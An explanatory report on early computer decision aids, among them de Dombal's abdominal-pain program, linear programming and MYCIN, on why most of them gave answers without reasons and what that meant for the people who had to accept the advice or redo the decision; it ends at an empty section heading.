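# Decision support systems that advise without explaining: accept the answer or redo the decision

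## Where computer advice came from and what it looked like

A decision aid is a computer program that recommends a solution to a decision problem, such as a diagnosis, a production plan or a forecast. Doctors, engineers and management scientists built many of them from the 1960s to the 1980s, and users often got an answer with little or no explanation. For example, a surgeon on night duty in a 1970s hospital might examine a patient with severe abdominal pain and enter the findings at a terminal, such as where the pain began, where it is now and whether the abdomen is tender. The screen shows "appendicitis", but the surgeon had been leaning towards waiting until morning. Operating would harm the patient if the appendix is healthy, and waiting could let an inflamed one burst.

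The word on the screen is the program's *advice*. The surgeon *accepts* the advice by acting on it as given, in this case by operating, and *rejects* it by setting it aside. Rejecting advice is also called *overriding* it when the system records the rejection. A surgeon who rejects the advice still needs a diagnosis, and can either fall back on the earlier hunch or *redo* the decision, which means working through the original findings again without using the program's answer. Someone who redoes the decision may also conclude that the patient has appendicitis, and so do what the program recommended, but only after the full work of a second diagnosis.

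That screen lacks both a *qualification* and an *explanation*, which are easy to confuse. A qualification states how far to rely on the advice, as in "appendicitis, 85 percent", a ranked list of diseases, or a range around a forecast. An explanation gives the reasons for the advice in this case, in a form the surgeon can check, such as "appendicitis, because the pain moved from the navel to the lower right and the patient is tender there".

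A probability and a list of reasons cannot replace each other. Suppose the patient says the same pain has come and gone twice before. The surgeon cannot tell from "85 percent" whether the program took those episodes into account, but can see from the list of reasons that it did not. The reasons, however sensible, do not show how many patients with exactly those signs turn out to have something else. Real programs could supply one without the other. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, described a family of diagnostic programs from the 1970s that scored a patient's findings against stored profiles of diseases. The doctor got a ranking of the candidates, which is a kind of qualification, but no account of how the program had arrived at it.

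The surgeon's difficulty is a general one. What can a person do with an answer when the reasons for it stay hidden?

### Three traditions

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen observe in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013, first presented in 1989) that the idea of getting advice from a computer seems to have arisen more or less independently in three fields. People in information systems and optimisation called the programs decision support systems, researchers on human judgment called them decision aids, and artificial intelligence researchers called them expert systems. Lehner and colleagues call all of them "decision aids" because each ran an analysis that the user would probably not have carried out alone, and recommended a solution based on it. This report uses the term in the same broad sense.

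Optimisation has the longest history on computers. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* starts with the mathematician George Dantzig, who joined the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1952 and began putting linear programming onto its experimental machines. Linear programming finds the best plan, for instance the cheapest, among all the plans that respect a given set of limits. From about 1964, more powerful machines such as IBM's System/360 made it worthwhile for large companies to build management information systems. These turned accounting and transaction records into regular reports for managers, who still had to decide what to do about them.

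In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) complained that these systems had done little to change managers' decisions. Writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they looked back over the years from 1955 to 1970 and divided decisions by how structured they are. In a fully structured decision, someone can write down procedures for noticing the problem, generating solutions and choosing among them. Their example is a simple stockroom with known demand, predictable deliveries and clear costs. When stock falls below a set level, a program uses a formula to choose the order quantity automatically. In the least structured decisions, a manager has to use judgment even to decide what the problem is.

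Only some of the systems built in the management tradition produced an answer. According to Power's summary, Steven Alter studied 56 systems in the field and sorted them into seven types. Optimisation models generated a best solution within constraints, and suggestion models worked out a specific recommendation for a fairly well-understood task. The other five types gave access to data or calculated the consequences of a possible action. Management scientists, business-school researchers and companies' own systems staff built the systems for managers and planners.

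The term "decision support system" came out of this work, and its meaning has shifted a good deal. Power traces its first use to a 1971 article by Gorry and Scott Morton in the *Sloan Management Review*. Their working paper from February of that year still used "management decision systems" for programs that help with largely unstructured problems and "structured decision systems" for the rest. Scott Morton recalls in *Reflections of Decision Support Pioneers* that two colleagues had started a company called Management Decision Systems, and that the new term also made it clearer that the idea applied to people other than managers. So the stockroom program, which selects its own answer, was outside the category at first. Some who used the term in the 1970s meant an interactive tool that did not dictate an answer but let people try out data and models on a problem with no set procedure.

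In the opening paper of Fick and Sprague's *Decision Support Systems*, the proceedings of a 1980 meeting in Austria, Ralph Sprague reported that few existing systems completely satisfied that definition. Some authors had widened it to include any system that makes some contribution to a decision, which excludes little besides routine transaction processing. This report uses the wider definition, which covers very different kinds of system. In *What was the first computerized decision support system (DSS)?*, Power lists linear programming software, Scott Morton's system for managers and a program that helped to forecast the 1952 American presidential election as candidates, but favours SAGE, the computer network for North American air defence.

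The election forecast belongs to the second tradition, that of statistics and decision analysis. Decision analysis means choosing by weighing how likely each outcome is against how good or bad it would be. This tradition was applied mainly in medicine. Shortliffe and Clancey, in *Anticipating the Second Decade*, the closing chapter of a 1984 collection on artificial intelligence in medicine, describe the 1960s as the first decade of research on computers and medical decisions. They write that physicians and engineers tried formal statistics first because those methods had been impractical without a computer. Researchers also tried numerical pattern recognition, simulations of the body's processes and step-by-step procedures for routine clinical chores. The intended users were doctors diagnosing or treating patients.

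Schwartz and colleagues wrote that, except in extremely narrow clinical domains, each technique in this early work had proved to have little or no practical value. Two of those colleagues, Patil and Szolovits, worked on the programs that came afterwards, so they were partly judging a competing school. The exception is also a large one, since it includes a surgical ward that sees the same complaint every week, with a short list of likely causes. Statistical work continued after it went out of fashion. Shortliffe and Clancey mention researchers who, by the end of the 1970s, were checking whether figures from patients in one region held for patients elsewhere.

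Expert systems grew out of the disappointment. An expert system is a program that applies knowledge taken from human specialists, often as if-then rules. According to Schwartz and colleagues, most observers in the early 1970s came to believe that a program with expert ability would have to imitate experts in some way, and researchers began to study how experienced clinicians solve problems. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, date the first demonstrations to the same years, on tasks such as symbolic mathematics and working out chemical structures. By the mid-1970s there were a handful of medical programs. MYCIN dealt with infections and their treatment, and CASNET with glaucoma. The Present Illness Program and INTERNIST covered a wider range of problems. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic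 Consultant*, say INTERNIST-I was meant to help physicians make multiple and complex diagnoses across all of general internal medicine.

Computer scientists and physicians built these programs together for practising doctors to use. Almost all the commercially successful rule-based programs, however, were outside medicine. Schwartz and colleagues list programs that diagnose trouble on telephone lines, plan maintenance for large power stations and configure computer systems. They attribute this success to the narrow tasks and the less serious consequences of mistakes, since a missed fault does less harm to a telephone company than a wrong diagnosis does to a seriously ill patient.

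The dates overlap, and eventually the methods did too. About fifteen years after their 1978 survey, Szolovits and Pauker reported that better techniques for handling probabilities had made it possible to build medical expert systems on a correct statistical basis.

### Accuracy as the builders' test

In all this medical work builders asked one thing of a program before anything else, which was how often its answers were right. Shortliffe and Clancey say that evaluators of diagnostic programs mostly looked at how accurate the decisions were, and that accuracy was usually the central concern of the design and the developers' own motive. They set out seven things that a builder ought to demonstrate:

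1. that doctors need help with the task;
2. that the program performs at the level of an expert;
3. that doctors can operate it without trouble;
4. that they come back to it when its use is optional;
5. that it changes how they manage patients;
6. that the patients are better off;
7. that the benefits justify the cost.

Builders had tested most systems only on the second point, and very few met even the first. Shortliffe and Clancey knew of no medical system that had rigorously passed all seven.

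There were decent reasons for starting with accuracy. In the 1960s it was an open question whether a machine could make a sound medical judgment, and a program that can't is not worth installing. Accuracy is also the easiest of the seven points to measure. It requires a set of cases, the opinions of some experts and what Shortliffe and Clancey call a "gold standard", an agreed way of settling who was correct, such as what the surgeon finds at operation. The later points require a working installation and doctors willing to use it. A percentage of correct answers can also be used to compare the program directly with the people it is meant to help, and a sceptical hospital will ask for that comparison first.

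The stockroom was slightly different. The formula gives the right quantity as long as the figures for demand, delivery and cost are right, so testing it means checking how well the model fits the business. But this test also assesses the answer without considering the person who has to act on it.

A hit rate measures how a program performs alone, so it doesn't show what happens when a doctor has to decide whether to follow the output. MYCIN's builders thought its decisions were excellent, but *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that they expected physicians to find the program unacceptable for "mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of those decisions. One was that most physicians seemed quite satisfied with their own way of choosing antibiotics, whatever the data on antibiotic use showed. The builders turned instead to a new system for cancer treatment.

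Shortliffe and Clancey describe a growing recognition in the 1970s that a field devoted solely to reaching good decisions would miss several important problems, including how to build programs that could justify their advice in terms a physician could understand. When researchers asked physicians what they would want from a computer consultant, explanation of its diagnostic and treatment decisions was one of the six features they rated most important.

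### Users who answered for the outcome

The people at the terminal were usually professionals because when a decision is as well structured as re-ordering stock, the program can place the order itself. Power, Heavin and Keenan, in *Decision Systems Redux*, review sixty years of definitions and distinguish this kind of decision automation from decision support. The decision aids discussed here fall between the two, because the program selects the answer and a person has to act on it.

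That arrangement makes sense only where the program is sometimes wrong. Lehner and colleagues contrast advisory systems with an automatic pilot, to which a good pilot will comfortably hand over control in good weather. Advice on a diagnosis or a plan is much less dependable, and they call an infallible advisory system "almost a contradiction in terms". Where mistakes are likely and serious, someone trained to catch them has to check the output before it affects a patient or a factory, and hospitals and firms already employed such people.

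The builders of medical programs such as MYCIN and INTERNIST modeled them on the specialist consultant, and used the word "consultation" throughout their writings. A doctor with a puzzling case asks a specialist for an opinion but remains in charge of the patient. The doctor also expects to be able to ask the specialist "why do you think so?" and get an answer. Schwartz and colleagues held computer consultants to the same standard. They wrote that it was "obviously unreasonable" for a physician to rely on such programs if they gave no explanations, since any consultant has to justify its conclusions to the physician responsible for the patient's care.

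## What the programs computed and what they showed

A program calculates its answer in definite steps and holds a figure for each step at some point, whereas a specialist has to reconstruct the reasons for an opinion and may get them wrong. The builders of decision aids could therefore have shown much of the calculation, but the screen or printout usually showed only a small part of it. What was left out varied with the kind of program.

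### Bayesian diagnosis of abdominal pain

By January 1971, Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and several colleagues had a program for acute abdominal pain running in a surgical unit of the city's General Infirmary. A clinician filled in a form with the patient's history and examination results. At first, a research assistant typed these into the computer, as Hasman recounts in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999). The program then calculated a probability for each of seven common causes, including appendicitis and "non-specific abdominal pain", the label for pain that settles without anyone finding a cause. The clinician got back a printout in ordinary English.

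The program used Bayes' theorem, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It calculated the probability of a disease given the patient's findings by multiplying how common the disease is by how common those findings are among patients with the disease, then dividing by how common the findings are among all patients.

With only two possibilities, appendicitis or something else, the arithmetic is easier in odds. Suppose one patient with appendicitis arrives for every three without it, so the prior odds are 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25. Each finding has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it occurs in patients with appendicitis than in those without it. Multiplying the prior odds by these ratios gives the new odds.

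One finding with a ratio of 27 turns odds of 1 to 3 into 27 to 3, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.90. Three findings with a ratio of 3 each have the same effect, because 3 × 3 × 3 is also 27. Suppose someone recorded one finding wrongly and it has to be removed from the calculation.

| | One strong finding | Three weaker findings |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Likelihood ratios | 27 | 3, 3 and 3 |
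| Odds after all findings | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Probability on the screen | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability without the misrecorded finding | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The patient with one strong finding is back at the starting probability, which is that of the average admission. The patient with three weaker findings still probably has appendicitis. A surgeon who sees only "0.90" can't tell which patient's notes need a second look. The program had the ratio for each finding, because it had multiplied these ratios to calculate the probability.

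Replacing the wrong finding with the correct one can lower the probability of appendicitis more than removing it does. If the correct entry counts against appendicitis as strongly as the wrong one counted for it, the probability drops to 0.50 for the three-finding patient and to about 0.01 for the one-finding patient.

Misrecording was a practical worry in Leeds. De Dombal's group checked how much observers varied on every item the program might use, and according to Hasman they found that clinicians interpreted some items quite differently. They left those items out and wrote precise definitions for the rest. That reduces recording errors, but the surgeon reading the printout still cannot see how much any one entry affected the result.

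Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the findings are independent of one another among patients with the same disease. A tender abdomen, tensed muscles and pain when the doctor's hand lifts away can all come from the same irritated lining, and a patient with one of them will often have the others. If three such findings are in effect one finding reported three times, the correct ratio for the set is 3 and the correct probability is 0.50, but the screen still shows 0.90. In *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (1979), Rogers, Ryack and Moeller cite work from 1975 arguing that even small dependencies between symptoms raise the error rate substantially. Szolovits describes in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics* how researchers later generalised these simple formulas into Bayesian networks, which can represent findings that tend to occur together.

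Accuracy also depended on the probabilities used in the formula. De Dombal's group tried the program with probabilities counted from patients' records and again with clinicians' estimates. Rogers and colleagues report that it was 91.1 percent correct with the records and 82.2 percent correct with the estimates. The printed numbers would have looked equally certain in both versions.

Prior odds also differ between hospitals because, as Hasman points out, different referral policies produce a different mix of patients. If a hospital sees nine patients without appendicitis for each one with it, the findings that gave 0.90 in the example give 0.75. Hasman also notes that moving the program to a new site took much extra work, including training for the clinicians.

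### The 1971 trial

De Dombal's group tested the program against the hospital's doctors from January to December 1971, on 304 emergency patients. The program used the data that the registrar, a middle-ranking surgeon, had collected on first seeing the patient. The group kept the program's output from the clinical team so that it would not influence treatment. In most cases an operation later showed what had been wrong.

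The program's most probable disease was correct in 279 of the 304 patients, or 91.8 percent. The most senior doctor to see each patient was correct in 242, or 79.6 percent. Registrars were correct in 77.0 percent and junior house surgeons in 72.2 percent, although the house surgeons saw only 266 of the patients. The clearest difference was in diagnosing appendicitis. The program identified 84 of the 85 patients who had it and wrongly diagnosed it in six patients with non-specific pain. The senior doctors identified 75 and wrongly diagnosed it in 27 others. The group estimated that surgeons who followed the program in every case would have operated on six patients unnecessarily. The actual surgeons did so twenty-odd times, and kept six patients with appendicitis waiting for more than eight hours.

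The comparison was unfair to the program in one way, because the senior doctor often arrived hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. In another way the program's task was easy, because de Dombal's group had chosen a complaint for which seven diagnostic categories cover almost everybody. Less than 3 percent of the patients had something else. Eight of the program's 25 failures were such patients, with conditions it could not name, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. In two more, the clinicians could not agree on what to enter, and the program gave no diagnosis. Excluding those ten raises its score to 94.9 percent, but the group rightly preferred the lower figure, since a hospital can't know in advance which patients will fit those categories.

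The program divides a total probability of 100 percent among seven diseases, so a patient with a bleeding cyst, which is not one of them, still gets seven figures, and one may be high. "Appendicitis, 90 percent" means 90 percent on the assumption that the patient has one of the seven diseases. As Hasman notes, the clinician has to judge whether that assumption holds when deciding if the patient is suitable for the program.

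The group also reported that the program gave the eventual diagnosis an average probability of 84.7 percent. They took this to mean that when the program was wrong, the right disease was usually its next choice. The average doesn't establish that, because it would be the same if the program gave the right disease an average of 92 percent in the 279 patients it classified correctly and zero in the other 25. A doctor deciding whether to look further down the list would need to know where the right disease usually ranked when the program's first choice was wrong.

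The trial was a good test of the calculation, and its result was strong, but it did not show what doctors would do with the advice. Later work examined that, most importantly the study of 16,737 patients that Adams, Chan and colleagues report in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986).

### Linear programming

Planning programs had no diseases to weigh up and usually no probabilities. Take a workshop that makes desks and cabinets in batches. A batch of desks earns £5,000 and uses 6 machine-hours and 1 load of timber. A batch of cabinets earns £4,000 and uses 4 machine-hours and 2 loads of timber. The workshop has 24 machine-hours and 6 loads. With x batches of desks and y of cabinets, neither of them negative, and profit in thousands of pounds, the manager wants to

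maximise 5x + 4y, subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6.

The plans that respect both limits fill a four-sided area on a graph, and a best plan always lies at one of its corners. Making nothing earns 0, making only cabinets earns 12 from three batches, and making only desks earns 20 from four batches. The fourth corner, where both resources run out, is at x = 3 and y = 1.5 and earns 21. The program reports this plan as three batches of desks and one and a half of cabinets.

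A manager who had planned to make only desks might well ask why. Checking four corners is easy, but a real plan has far too many of them for anyone to go through. There is a much shorter argument. Give each machine-hour a price of 0.75 and each load of timber a price of 0.5, and use those prices to add the two limits together:

0.75 × (6x + 4y) + 0.5 × (x + 2y) = 5x + 4y

0.75 × 24 + 0.5 × 6 = 21

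The top line is the profit of any plan. No plan can use more than 24 machine-hours or 6 loads, so the top line can't exceed the bottom one, which is 21. The recommended plan earns exactly 21, so no other plan can earn more. Mathematicians call the values assigned to a machine-hour and a load dual prices.

The prices also help in running the workshop. One more machine-hour is worth 0.75, or £750. With 25 hours, the best plan becomes 3.25 batches of desks and 1.375 of cabinets, and the profit rises to 21.75. The manager should therefore hire an extra hour at £600 but not at £900. One more load of timber is worth £500. These values hold only over a range. Once the workshop has 36 machine-hours, only timber limits production, and a further hour adds no profit.

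With dual prices, the manager can confirm in a few multiplications that the plan is the best one, without solving the problem again or knowing how the program searched for it. The Leeds printout did not allow this check. The simplex method, the standard way of solving such problems by computer, produces the dual prices along with the plan, so a report that lists only the batches leaves out prices the program has already computed.

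However, the prices prove only that the plan is best within the model, not that a batch of desks really earns £5,000. The plan stays the best one as long as that figure is between £2,000 and £6,000, so a modest error does no harm. At £7,000 the manager's original idea is better, because four batches of desks earn £28,000 and the recommended mix earns £27,000. The bare plan doesn't show how close the workshop is to that point. A manager can check the proof by hand when there are two limits, but needs a computer when there are several hundred, even though the proof is just as valid.

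### Decision analysis and acute renal failure

After making a diagnosis, the surgeon still has to weigh how bad each possible mistake would be before deciding what to do. Most diagnostic programs left this step out. Rogers and colleagues cite a 1973 observation by a group at MIT that most models treat all misdiagnoses as equally serious.

The MIT group had tried to do better. It was led by G. Anthony Gorry, who also co-wrote the 1971 framework for management systems. *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project* (Gorry, 1972) describes a program in three parts. The first stored medical knowledge as probabilities linking diseases to signs and symptoms, and as "utilities" that put pain, danger, money and skilled time on a single scale. The second used Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each disease as evidence came in. The third chose the next step by working out the expected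 harm of the best available treatment, and then whether any further test would reduce that harm by more than the test itself would add. If no test would, the program recommended ending the tests and treating the patient.

The surgeon's choice illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose that operating on a healthy appendix does 10 units of harm, waiting with an inflamed one does 40, and the right choice does none. If the probability of inflammation is 0.25, operating has an expected harm of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, and waiting has 0.25 × 40 = 10. The advice is therefore to operate, even though the appendix is probably healthy. A perfectly reliable test that does 2 units of harm would reduce the expected total from 7.5 to 2, but one that does 8 would raise it.

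For a frail patient, for whom an unnecessary operation does 20 units of harm, the expected harm becomes 15 for operating and 10 for waiting, so the advice reverses even though the probability of appendicitis has not changed. If the program displays only "operate" or "wait", a surgeon who disagrees cannot tell whether the disagreement is about the probability of disease or the harm assigned to the operation. The surgeon might reasonably defer to a program about how often a sign goes with a disease, but has much less reason to defer to it about how a particular patient feels about risk.

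Gorry's program showed much of its diagnostic working. In a sample session on congenital heart disease, with 35 possible diseases, the user could ask at any moment for the most probable ones. The program referred to diseases by number unless the user asked for a name. Early on, the defect atrio-ventricular communis had a probability of 0.03. After the user entered one heart murmur, a different defect stood at 0.85, leaving at most 0.15 for all the others. The user then entered a leftward axis on the electrocardiogram, and atrio-ventricular communis rose to 0.43. A further murmur raised it to 0.71, and the program recommended that diagnosis, with the runner-up at 0.23. A user who compared these figures could work out that the axis had counted for a lot, but not why.

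Gorry reported that the program matched experts in two areas, bone tumours and congenital heart disease, but he thought neither was a satisfactory test. The examinations were so cheap that their order hardly mattered, and the group had no doctors available to help define the treatments. Acute renal failure, the sudden loss of kidney function, was harder because it involved fifteen diseases, treatments that could do harm, and tests that could make the patient worse. The utilities were based on a kidney specialist's opinions, and the probabilities also came from expert opinion.

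The program duplicated the decisions of expert clinicians in about 90 percent of the cases tried, according to *Automating Judgmental Decision Making for a Serious Medical Problem*. It was judged against what other experts would do, whereas in Leeds an operation usually showed who was right. Experts had also supplied the program's numbers. The result shows that the method can reproduce expert judgment, but not whether patients would have done better.

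Gorry was not satisfied with it, and in 1973 he published an assessment of the work. The builders of MYCIN, the program for infections, later called this assessment a landmark and quoted it at length in their chapter *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. Gorry thought decision analysis was useful once somebody had reduced a problem to a small, well-defined choice between actions, but that it could not be the only basis for a program to help clinicians with something like kidney disease. He named three problems that a better program would have to solve: identifying the right medical concepts, developing a language for them, and explanation. He wrote that if experts were to use and improve a program directly, "it must be able to explain the reasons for its actions".

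Gorry argued that the program should identify the steps of its deduction and the facts it had used, in terms a physician could understand, so that the expert could correct any that were wrong. An expert who sees only "0.71" can disagree with it but can't fix it, because the figure doesn't show which of the many stored probabilities is wrong. MYCIN's builders extended this argument to the doctors who would eventually use such programs, and they wrote in their chapter that Gorry's paper had influenced them greatly.

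The program decided well by the standard its builders had set, and its method made explicit the value of a diagnostic test or the harm a mistake would do, which few doctors ever do. But Gorry found the medical understanding behind the figures inadequate. The program's knowledge of a disease consisted entirely of conditional probabilities, so it had no account of how kidneys fail to pass on to its users.

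### Were the answers unqualified?

Most early diagnostic programs produced a probability or a ranking, although people often describe these early systems as giving unqualified answers such as "appendicitis". Rogers and colleagues reviewed 58 tested systems and found that 60 percent used a method based on Bayes' theorem, which must calculate a probability before it can produce a diagnosis. The programs that scored findings against stored disease profiles produced at least a ranking.

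The builders in Leeds compared their program to a stethoscope, whose evidence a clinician is free to disregard. They put the word "diagnosis" in inverted commas when they meant the computer's. They thought the one thing a clinician had to understand about computing was that the machine was fallible and its output only indicated probabilities.

MYCIN attached a certainty factor to its conclusions, from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). When two rules supported the same conclusion, the program multiplied the second factor by the difference between 1 and the first, then added the result to the first. Factors of 0.4 and 0.5, for example, combine to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. With this method, the builders didn't have to collect the full set of probabilities that Bayes' theorem requires. But the factor measured how strongly the rules supported a conclusion, so a doctor could not read 0.7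 as meaning that the conclusion would be true for seven patients in ten. As with the likelihood ratios, one strong rule could produce the same figure as two weaker ones.

The usual description fits some programs better. Rogers and colleagues include decision trees, which reach a conclusion by following branches through a series of questions, usually with two possible answers each. Such a program doesn't have to compute a probability, so it may have none to print. Linear programming also produces a single exact plan, correct to any number of decimal places, even if the profit figures used to calculate it were partly guesses.

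Even when a program printed numbers, it was not obvious how to use them. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods analysed a hypothetical computer consultant that lists diagnoses with a measure of likelihood for each, and asked which one the user should treat as the machine's solution. It might be the most likely diagnosis, or the one that ranks first after weighting by the consequences, as in the frail patient's case. The list might also contain several likely diagnoses, or none.

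Woods's sharper objection was that programs often displayed their scores as if the distances between them meant something. Many programs computed the scores by non-standard methods, and the results usually supported only a ranking, in which a disease with a higher score was a better candidate than one with a lower score. Suppose the screen shows appendicitis at 80, an inflamed gallbladder at 75 and a blocked bowel at 20. A surgeon will naturally treat the first two as nearly equal candidates and forget the third. If the scores only rank the diseases, then 80, 30 and 29 would have conveyed the same information, but the surgeon would have seen appendicitis as far ahead of the other two. The surgeon might order different tests in the two cases, even though nothing about the patient had changed.

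Woods left readers to judge how closely real programs resembled the hypothetical one, and gave no measurements of how often users misread such scores. The objection is still sound within its limits, because it follows from what the scores are. It applies to scores produced by informal rules and much less to the Leeds probabilities, which had a definite meaning even if dependent findings or a different mix of patients could make them wrong.

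Far fewer programs gave reasons than gave numbers. MYCIN, which could display the rules it had used, was an exception. Rogers and colleagues wrote that in a well-planned system the user should be able to question the logic and data behind a decision. But the factors they listed as seeming significant for an effective diagnostic system were the algorithm, the source of the data, the diseases, the findings, the test patients and the method of checking the diagnosis. They also recorded each system's accuracy. They did not tabulate whether a system could give its reasons, so the number that did is not known from their review. The review is still evidence of how a careful reader of the field in 1979 thought such programs should be compared.

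Programs that scored options for managers also gave results without explaining them. The common method scores each option on every criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's importance, and adds up the results. With two equally important criteria, a computer that scores 0.9 for hardware and 0.5 for software gets the same total, 0.7, as one that scores 0.7 for both. In *Knowledge-Based Explanation in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (1993), Bohanec and Rajkovič observe that people who have the totals then ask how they came about and why they are as they are, which can't be learned from the totals alone. Their own program, DECMAK, kept the intermediate judgments and could show them. When it rated one microcomputer unacceptable for Slovenian schools, it could trace the rating to an inadequate monitor, poor black-and-white graphics and the lack of a local network connection.

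## Why users were left to accept the answer or start again

A school official who disagreed with DECMAK's rating of a microcomputer could go back and dispute the judgment about its monitor. Most decision aids let the user accept or reject only the whole answer. Woods, who worked at Westinghouse's research centre, blamed this on how designers had divided the work between the program and the person.

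### A session with the computer consultant

A session with Woods's hypothetical computer consultant has five steps:

1. The user starts the session.
2. The program asks for the data it needs, and the user supplies them.
3. The program offers a solution.
4. The user may ask for an explanation, if the program can give one.
5. The user accepts the solution or overrides it.

The user therefore has to gather data for the program and filter out its bad solutions. Designers had concentrated on the third step and left people to do whatever the program could not, such as examining the patient. Woods wrote that their real design question had become how to "use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment".

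If the program has no question about earlier attacks of pain, the surgeon has nowhere to enter them. Woods came across a proposal to let physicians report facts they considered important even if the program didn't use them. That might make a surgeon more willing to accept the diagnosis, but it wouldn't change the diagnosis.

At the fifth step, the surgeon may agree with most of the program's reasoning but doubt one part, and the session offers no way to agree with only part of it. With patience, the surgeon could run the program again with one finding changed and compare the results to see how much that finding affected the answer. This would not help with facts the program never asks for.

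Some developers left out the explanation on purpose, so better software would not have helped their users. Woods had heard makers of commercial systems worry that if they displayed the rule trace, the record of the rules a program used to reach its advice, competitors could collect enough traces to build a similar product. Some firms with fault-diagnosis programs feared that good explanations would train their staff, who might then leave and compete with them.

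Human advisers can produce the same kind of session. Woods cites studies from 1980 of the advice universities gave their computer users. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought about them and announced a solution with little explanation of how they had reached it. Often the solution was for a problem similar to the user's, but not the one the user had.

### Responsibility without authority

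The surgeon is responsible for the operation and can in principle override the program, but Woods doubted that users would have that authority in practice. Colleagues can blame a surgeon who accepts wrong advice for missing a mistake that a competent surgeon would have caught. They can also blame one who overrides correct advice, because the printout is in the patient's notes and the hospital installed the program for its accuracy. The program gives no reasons that the surgeon could criticise, so the surgeon can only appeal to the personal judgment that the program was supposed to improve on.

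Woods called this a responsibility-authority double bind and saw two likely ways out of it. Some users would always reject the advice, finding or inventing reasons to consider the program unreliable. Others would never override it, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them.

Both habits waste the user's *discrimination*, the ability to accept correct advice more often than wrong advice. Woods distinguished this ability from how much evidence a person needs before rejecting a solution. A surgeon may be very good at recognising doubtful diagnoses and still accept all of them if only certainty seems to justify an override.

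The builders compared their systems to specialist consultants. Woods replied that people who refer a problem to a specialist generally hand over both authority and responsibility, so the specialist makes the decision and answers for it. The computer consultant in effect made the decision, but the user still had to answer for it.

Woods cites earlier reports of the double bind with other decision aids and in industrial automation. He presents "always" or "never" accepting the system's answer as a danger in the design, and doesn't say how many users did either.

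Fear of blame is also not the only possible cause. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a similar all-or-nothing pattern from the worker's gains, losses and effort alone. In its model, a worker decides what share of the tasks to hand to a program and how hard to check its output. Each extra task handed over adds the same expected gain or loss, so the best share is either none or all. In the main illustration, the worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The worker is right 75 percent of the time and the program 65 percent. If the worker can't detect the program's errors, it is best to do every task when each takes slightly less than 1.4 units of effort, and to hand over every task when each takes slightly more. A user who never overrides the program may therefore be making a reasonable choice, rather than being timid or careless.

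### Five missing wires

Woods took his most concrete example from a 1984 account by Finegold of programs that lay out integrated circuits. Such a program decides where the components go and runs the wires between them. According to Finegold, an experienced designer had to choose between letting the machine do all the work and doing it all without it. If the program left five wires unconnected, the engineer was supposed to connect them. But the engineer did not know why the program had placed the components where it did, or why the last wires would not fit, so they had to "rethink the entire problem from the beginning".

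Unlike the surgeon, this engineer can easily see the fault, and the program has done most of the job. But wires compete for the same space, so adding the missing ones may mean moving others that the program has already placed. By contrast, if a stockroom program left five lines of an order blank, a clerk could fill them in and keep the rest, because the number of brooms to buy doesn't depend on the number of light bulbs.

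Suppose the gap between two components has room for three wires, and the program has run A, B and C through it. A fourth wire, D, also has to get through, so the engineer must move one of the three. If every other gap is also full, each move pushes out another wire, and the engineer has three choices each time. There are 3 first moves, 9 sequences of two moves and 243 sequences of five, and most of them may still leave a wire without a route.

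Now suppose the engineer learns that B has to be short, that C has to stay away from a power line, and that A is in the gap only because the program routed it first. A is clearly the wire to move. The engineer still has to work out where to put it, but now knows which parts of the layout can change. Knowing why D failed would also help. If the gap was merely full, the engineer can move a wire, but if the components are too close together, no rearrangement of the wires will work.

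Operators of large industrial plants had the same trouble with instructions that designers had written in advance. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, describe instructions for typical accidents, such as a large or a small break in a steam pipe. Real accidents vary much more than these categories, and some equipment may be out for repair. Rasmussen and Goodstein therefore wanted operators to treat the instructions as recommendations and adapt them. But an operator who doesn't know what the designer assumed can't tell which steps are safe to change.

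The manuals usually explained how each part of the plant worked, but seldom why the designer had chosen it. The reasons were company habits or the designer's own preferences. By the time an operating company asked, the person who knew had often moved to another job, and someone had to search the minutes of old project meetings. The missing reasons mattered most when an operator was considering overriding an interlock, a device that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold.

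One way to repair a plan without knowing the reasons for it was to set some parts by hand and let the program work out the rest again. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, reports informal experiments on this at MIT. A screen showed a grid with time along one side and a scale of possible responses along the other. The brightness of each point showed its reward. The operator had to find the path with the largest total reward, moving only between neighbouring levels from one time step to the next.

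The researchers expected people to see the best path by eye, but people could not. Next, the operator picked a few points and the computer joined them by always taking the most rewarding next step, which also worked poorly. It worked much better when the operator picked the points and the computer calculated the best possible path between each pair. Choosing the points also saved a lot of computing. For example, if a path can move by at most one level per step and must be at the same level at steps 0 and 4, it can reach only 11 points in between. The operator could then look at the result, notice that it was foolish or broke a rule the computer didn't know about, and try again. When the computer rechecked longer stretches, it had not yet found a better path than the combined one.

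Sheridan doesn't report scores or the number of subjects, and the puzzle was far simpler than a circuit. Still, the method would suit Finegold's engineer, who could fix the positions of the few wires that mattered and have the program lay out the others again. The program would have to accept such instructions, and it still wouldn't explain each new layout.

### Checking a computer that decides better

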